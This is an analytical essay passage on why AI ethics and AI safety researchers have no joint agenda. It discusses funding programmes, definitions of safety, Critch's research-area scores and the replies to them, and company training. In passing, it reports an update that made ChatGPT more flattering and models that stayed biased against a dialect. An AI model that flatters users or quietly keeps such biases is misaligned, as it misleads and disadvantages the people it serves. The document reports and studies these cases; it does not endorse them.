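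Suppose a research team wants to study a pretrial risk tool that developers trained in one county and a court now uses in another. Under the fairness programme, the team could ask whether the tool's errors fall more heavily on Black defendants after the move. Under the safety programme, it could ask how far accuracy might drop in the new county and whether the tool would report its uncertainty accurately. A proposal to guarantee that no group's error rate would exceed a stated limit after the move might have qualified for either programme, because the safety call's list of safety properties was explicitly incomplete. But that list did not include fairness, and the fairness call included no request for researchers concerned with loss of control. Applicants could combine the two concerns, but neither call gave them a particular reason to.

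The two programmes also involved different disciplines. NSF's division for information and intelligent systems took part in both. The fairness programme also involved another NSF division, for the behavioural sciences, and its call encouraged work informed by social science, although every project needed a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. The safety programme also involved NSF divisions for computing and computer networks, and its call emphasised mathematical proof and rigorous testing.

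Both calls limited the private partner's involvement in the research. Amazon paid part of the cost but had no role in choosing the winners. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in proposals. The partners still had their own reasons for paying. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the safety programme, equal to a quarter of the planned total, and classed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

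The funded projects mostly stayed within their programme's subject. The CCC Blog records ten fairness awards in March 2020. A second round covered hiring, medicine, education, criminal justice and human services, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Amazon's research site, Amazon Science, then announced thirteen more projects, on subjects including bias in machine learning and access to speech recognition.

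NSF's first safety awards, worth $10.9 million, went to eleven projects on subjects such as self-driving cars, power grids, robots and chatbots. Only one of the project summaries mentioned discrimination. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce limits on what an AI program generates, and expected the algorithms both to prevent bias and to align systems with human values. As described, this project combines ethics and safety concerns, but a short summary cannot show whether anyone from the ethics community helped define the limits.

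Comparing the programmes' spending is harder than comparing their calls. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, NSF's online list of fairness awards leaves out Amazon's share, so adding up the listed budgets would understate the total. NSF has since archived both the safe-learning and fairness programmes.

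## Explanations for the missing joint agenda

Separate funding programmes may have helped keep the two communities apart, and so may disagreements that no funder could resolve. Five explanations for the missing agenda are worth testing. They are compatible with one another, and most of the evidence for them is indirect. A good explanation should account for why papers that engage with the other community deal with values far more often than with robustness.

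### The same technique can serve different problems

One explanation starts from what makes something a single problem:

1. Two communities share a problem only if they accept the same problem statement.
2. Ethics and safety researchers would write different statements, even when they use the same technique.
3. Researchers count a result as progress only if it brings their own problem closer to a solution.
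4. A common technique therefore gives neither community a reason to take up the other's problem.

Andrus and colleagues argue that researchers in each field chose mathematical tools to suit the danger they fear. Fairness researchers concentrate on individual models and imperfect data, while safety researchers work at the most general level and treat machine learning as just another tool.

The AI ethics and AI safety communities may have a common problem that they have described too narrowly. Almost any two problems look different when described in enough detail. Falls in hospitals and on building sites, for example, harm different people, but it could still be sensible to study them together.

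Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety more broadly, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. By this definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy already counts as safety research. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the views of safety researchers, who tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems and increasingly see their field as a branch of safety engineering. They want people to judge efforts to prevent harm on their merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between them.

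*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) also defines safety broadly, as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions". A loan model that accidentally discriminates would be unsafe by this definition. The definition is harder to apply if a bank knows that a rule hurts some applicants and keeps it for profit, because that harm may not count as "unintended".

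*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compares such definitions with an older one from safety science, the engineering discipline behind many industrial standards. Under the older definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers have mostly looked for direct, often physical damage, such as burns and broken bones. Fearnley and Habli find that in AI the word has spread to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is an improvement. By the older definition, the algorithm that kept sick patients out of a care programme might count as unsafe because it affected their health, but a biased refusal of a loan probably would not. Injustice and extinction are both additions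 to the older definition, so neither community can claim it.

Even the broadest definition of a field only determines which projects belong to it, and that doesn't give their researchers a joint agenda. Cancer and broken legs both belong to medicine, but nobody expects a surgeon who sets bones to help design a cancer trial. Calling bias a safety issue also doesn't mean that safety researchers will look for it. *AI Safety* (2024) warns that the safety agenda may favour visible harms over structural disadvantages, which developers may learn about only if the people who suffer them speak up.

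A shared definition could still change who gets invited to safety workshops, because a workshop that accepted Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account could not reject a paper on bias as off-topic. Their argument is therefore a better reason to remove institutional barriers than to doubt that the problems differ.

### Different estimates of what more research would achieve

Judging projects on their merits means estimating how much good each would do, so two researchers can agree on a problem and still not work on it together if one thinks further progress would make little difference to what she cares about most.

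*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives ten research areas scores out of 10, including a score for neglect, which is higher when an area gets too little attention. Andrew Critch called the scores "entirely subjective". He wanted to help researchers who hoped to reduce "existential" risks, meaning those at least comparable to human extinction in moral importance.

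| Area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Computational social choice is the study of algorithms for making group decisions. Preference learning includes the methods behind RLHF.

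Critch gave robustness a low score because companies need reliable systems before they can sell them, so they will pay for this research anyway. He expected progress on robustness to bring new products to market sooner without making them much safer. He thought companies would most likely use preference learning to model consumers well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements they would click on. Similarly, he thought most research on aligning one AI system with one user would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

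Critch based his high scores on what he called governance demands, social and political pressures on companies such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. A company can easily claim that a demand is unreasonable if the technique for meeting it is still ten years away, but less easily once researchers have published a working method. Critch believed that research on fairness and interpretability already helped to make AI regulation seem feasible, and that regulators would later need the same kind of help to prevent catastrophes. He also worried that institutions relying heavily on AI would become opaque to one another and find it harder to cooperate. He hoped that work on accountability would encourage employees and regulators to ask whether technology companies should answer to more people.

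The researcher who gave these scores was motivated by extinction risk, yet he rated fairness, accountability and interpretability far above robustness and preference learning. By his estimates, two of the three problems proposed as common ground were poor choices. His scores also count against the view that safety researchers don't care about the ethics community's subjects.

But he valued fairness for a different reason than ethics researchers usually give. In a later comment he wrote that "when things are more fair, people fight less", which makes the world safer. He did not much mind that researchers had yet to agree on the best definition of fairness, because he cared more that technical researchers were thinking about fairness at all. The choice of definition matters a great deal, though, to an applicant whom one definition protects and another does not.

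### What Critch's critics disputed

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, replied to Critch and questioned the low score for robustness. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, but Christiano thought it more plausible that they weigh reliability against other qualities.

Suppose a company rates its systems out of 100 for reliability and for speed, and a new method adds 10 points of reliability. If the company always releases at a reliability of 80, the method lets it release a system that would otherwise have scored 70. Customers get the product sooner, but it is no more reliable. Now suppose the company releases when reliability and speed add up to 150, and that without the method it would have released a system scoring 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. With the method, it can release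 an earlier version that scores 90 and 60. Customers still get the product sooner, and it is also more reliable.

Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how companies behave. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, even though some expert testers had doubts about it. This suggests that companies do weigh factors other than reliability, although one case is not enough to settle the question.

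One of Critch's own calculations also shows why robustness might matter. If people carry out some risky operation with AI a million times, and want to be just 55 percent sure that none of them ends in disaster, the average chance p that each one is safe must satisfy

p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p ≈ 0.9999994

Nobody can test a system under every condition it will meet. Critch acknowledged that whether an operation will stay safe as conditions change is a question about robustness, and he considered the subject educational for that reason. Christiano replied that answering this question is basically the goal of robustness research, and that Critch had not explained why progress on it would help so little.

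Other readers used the argument about governance demands to dispute the low scores. A commenter called Nisan suggested that better alignment methods would make it easier to demand that companies stop releasing products that do what nobody wants. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, described how a developer might meet a demand that a system be fair. The developer would work out which behaviours are fair, train the system towards them with methods such as preference learning, and use robustness research to make sure it behaves that way in every situation. Fairness, which Critch scored at 6, would then require both preference learning and robustness, which he scored at 1.

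Daniel Filan objected to the high scores instead. He argued that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective, for example when an established company captures its regulator and gets rules that keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

The exchange shows that safety researchers disagreed among themselves about which work was worth doing. The forum post that Hendrycks helped write rated robustness to attack highest for importance. Critch scored a different kind of robustness, but the two ratings are too far apart for either to represent the community. Critch's scores also date from before ChatGPT, and he expected neglect to change quickly.

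Roytburg and Miller use the term "Distraction Argument" for the ethics community's view that attention to unlikely but extreme risks takes talent and money from people whom AI is already harming, and makes them wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. An ethics researcher who accepts this argument may turn down a joint project even if she expects it to succeed, because she thinks her time would do more good elsewhere.

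### Disagreement about turning social problems into formulas

Shah's method starts by working out which behaviours are fair. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that studying a system's behaviour is not enough to determine this. Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out its surroundings. But according to Selbst and colleagues, fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools inside them. Andrus and colleagues later applied the "abstraction traps" identified in this paper to AI safety.

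They give the example of a judge who uses a risk score to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. Suppose the software recommends detention for 20 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 white defendants. The judge follows every recommendation for the Black defendants but releases five of the 20 white defendants. The software's recommendations show no racial disparity by this measure, but the court detains 20 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other. A guarantee about the software doesn't extend to the court's outcomes unless it takes the judge's decisions into account.

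A formula can also leave out part of what the law means by discrimination. Under an American guideline, regulators suspect discrimination if one group's hiring rate is less than 80 percent of another's. An employer who hires 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.7 and fails. Fairness researchers have turned this ratio into a measure of bias, but in law it is only the first step. The employer can reply that its hiring test was job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicants can then show that it refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. So two employers with the same ratio may get different verdicts. Selbst and colleagues add that communities should be able to argue about what fairness means and change their minds, which is difficult once someone has written a definition into code.

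This critique is a particular problem for joint technical work because a method that both communities could use would have to work in different settings. AI ethics researchers might apply it to loans, and AI safety researchers to a future autonomous agent. Selbst and colleagues warn that a system that represents one setting accurately will not transfer to another. If they are right, the features that make a method easy to share may also make it worse at dealing with fairness.

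An engineer may reasonably ask what she should build instead, a complaint Roytburg and Miller call the "Scoping Argument". Calls for justice or inclusivity may be morally important, but they can be too vague to guide changes to a model's design or training. If others refuse to choose a formula, the developer still has to train the model on some measure and may choose a worse one without help.

The complaint applies to many general appeals to justice but only partly to Selbst and colleagues. They consider most individual papers on technical fairness excellent on their own terms. They want researchers to widen the system they study to include the people and institutions involved, and to pay attention to how those people make decisions. In the pretrial example, this is specific enough to act on, because an auditor could compare detention rates after the judge has ruled. Their point about changing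 definitions is harder to act on, because a benchmark has to keep its definition fixed long enough for researchers to compare results.

One weakness of this explanation is that the dispute does not divide ethics from safety. Selbst and colleagues were criticising their own field, where researchers had already published many mathematical definitions of fairness, and the same criticism applies to AI safety. Andrus and colleagues recommend that researchers first ask whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. Researchers who study automated vehicles, for instance, usually model the vehicles' effects on traffic without asking whether such vehicles should become the main form of transport. Anyone who proposes a joint agenda on robustness assumes that a technical project is worthwhile, and some members of both communities might disagree.

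### Companies combined both aims in training

A fourth explanation is that companies made an alliance unnecessary. A chatbot's developer regards insults to minorities and instructions for weapons as unwanted output, and can reduce both with the same training procedure. Only the developer can apply that procedure to its product, so each community can get what it wants faster by persuading the company than by persuading the other community.

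The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. From 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic used RLHF to make models both more obedient to instructions and less offensive, and companies began to report bias and misalignment results in the same documents. But the first calls for cooperation date from 2018, so company training cannot explain why no joint agenda appeared between then and 2022. Company training also has little bearing on loan models or the image classifiers used in much robustness research.

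Companies also seem to have treated the two aims unequally. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) observes that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. An ethics researcher who had lost her contacts inside a company would need allies more than before. The training did not solve the problems either. For example, models learned to avoid openly racist statements but remained biased against a dialect.

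Someone who favours this explanation could answer that a company can be the most useful partner without solving the problem. Only the company has the raters' records, the models' internal activations and the power to change the product. The public constitution for a chatbot, the closest thing to a joint project, depended on Anthropic's training method. On this view, companies redirected the demand for cooperation towards themselves rather than removing it.

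Critch's remark about commercial incentives extends the explanation to robustness, since a company that needs reliable products will pay for the research without either community asking. But its incentive is to make products reliable for customers who bring in money. If a model works badly for a group that makes up 1 percent of its users, fixing it may cost more than the company earns from them.

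### Separate agendas may be an advantage

Perhaps nothing failed. Most of the early proposals were calls for cooperation, and few people committed money or staff to them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging some problems, also set out what the communities may gain by staying apart:

1. Researchers with different assumptions notice different dangers.
2. Merging their agendas would require compromises that might weaken both lines of work.
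3. By avoiding disputes over values, each group can concentrate on definite goals and protect its funding from political conflict.
4. Separate agendas may therefore produce more useful research in total than a joint one.

The benefit depends on somebody comparing the results. If two laboratories measure the same quantity by different methods, agreement between them is strong evidence that both are right. Ethics and safety researchers mostly measure different quantities, so they rarely check each other's answers this way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge other disadvantages of separation. Groups that never talk may reinvent each other's ideas, believe caricatures of each other and overlook dangers that arise where their subjects overlap.

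Harm from many AI systems acting together may be a problem the two fields share. Safety researchers have warned that making each system safe will not guarantee good results when many interact. Ethics researchers have warned that systems built from the same components may share the same weaknesses. If ten banks use the same lending model, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be refused by all ten, and an attacker who learns to fool it can defraud all ten. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on such dangers among the 163 that engaged closely with the other field or integrated its concerns.

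The separation may also affect policy. Roytburg and Miller complain that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics offer fewer technical solutions and do not cover long-term catastrophes. A government that relied on either alone would get an incomplete picture.

These objections support regular contact and a few joint projects on dangers that neither community can study alone, but they don't justify a common agenda on robustness, interpretability or values. A government can read both sets of recommendations, and researchers can borrow a method without adopting its inventor's goals. The case for separation is weakest for the conflicts between safeguards described earlier, which neither community is likely to find alone.

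### Which explanations fit the uneven record

Bridging papers address values roughly two to three times as often as disengaged papers, but they do not address robustness at all. They also offer fewer interpretability methods, though that difference may be due to chance.

| Explanation | Where one would expect most joint work | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|
| The problems differ | Where the problem statements overlap | Good, if they overlap most on values |
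| Research seems worth more in some areas | Interpretability and accountability, by Critch's scores | Right about robustness, wrong about interpretability |
| Formulas leave out too much | Robustness, where the formulas are most alike | Poor |
| Companies took over both aims | Subjects that product training does not cover | Poor |
| Separation is useful | No particular subject | No test |
| The barriers are purely social | All subjects about equally | Poor |

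The claim that the problems differ fits the results best. Safety and ethics researchers can both ask whose values a chatbot should follow, and both can object if only its developer decides. It is harder to find one question about robustness that covers altered photographs, unfamiliar conditions and unequal service to dialect speakers. But this is easy to say in hindsight, and people who had expected values to be the most divisive subject could have predicted the reverse with equal confidence. A fair test would require someone to rate how much the problem statements overlap without knowing which subjects the bridging papers cover.

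Critch's low score for robustness correctly predicted that it would attract little joint work, but he scored preference learning just as low. One could defend the score for preference learning, because many bridging papers are about how to decide among competing values, which is closer to computational social choice, and he gave that a 7. His 8 for interpretability cannot be defended this way, since only two bridging papers offered methods for it.

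The disputes over formulas and company training have the opposite difficulty. Both give reason to expect little cooperation on values, because formulas leave out the most in that area and companies did the most there to combine the two aims. Yet disagreement may have drawn researchers together. Companies gave both communities something specific to argue about by using reward models and written principles in products with millions of users.

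Roytburg and Miller note that the communities share many themes but remain separate, and conclude that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". They blame separate conferences, funding and university departments, and what they call the high social and professional cost of working across the divide.

Common themes are weak evidence that only separate conferences and funders keep AI ethics and AI safety apart, since researchers can use the same word for different problems. Roytburg and Miller also suggest that the Distraction and Scoping Arguments underlie the separation, and they trace those arguments to deep intellectual disagreements about risk, evidence and moral priorities. Separate conferences and funders alone should have reduced contact on values about as much as on robustness.

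A social barrier could still produce the uneven record if it were higher for some subjects than for others. Engineers do most robustness research, and in the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than those in governance or social research. Philosophers and lawyers who write about values may find it easier to move between the communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that some of the tension may come from the mix of disciplines in each field, and propose that anthropologists investigate this. They also say that funding and lobbying may be the main causes of open hostility, but they did not study either. A barrier between disciplines would be only partly social, though, because training in a discipline also teaches people what counts as a good question and a convincing answer.

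Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a paper as bridging only if it discussed the other field's positions. This may exaggerate the pattern, because an essay on values will naturally discuss them, while a paper on a new defence need not. None of the 32 confrontational papers dealt with robustness either, although one would expect six or seven to do so if they covered the topic as often as other papers. Safety and ethics researchers evidently do not argue about robustness any more than they cooperate on it. A study that looked for papers testing a defence separately on different groups of people, whether or not they discussed the other community, might find more shared work on robustness than either survey did.
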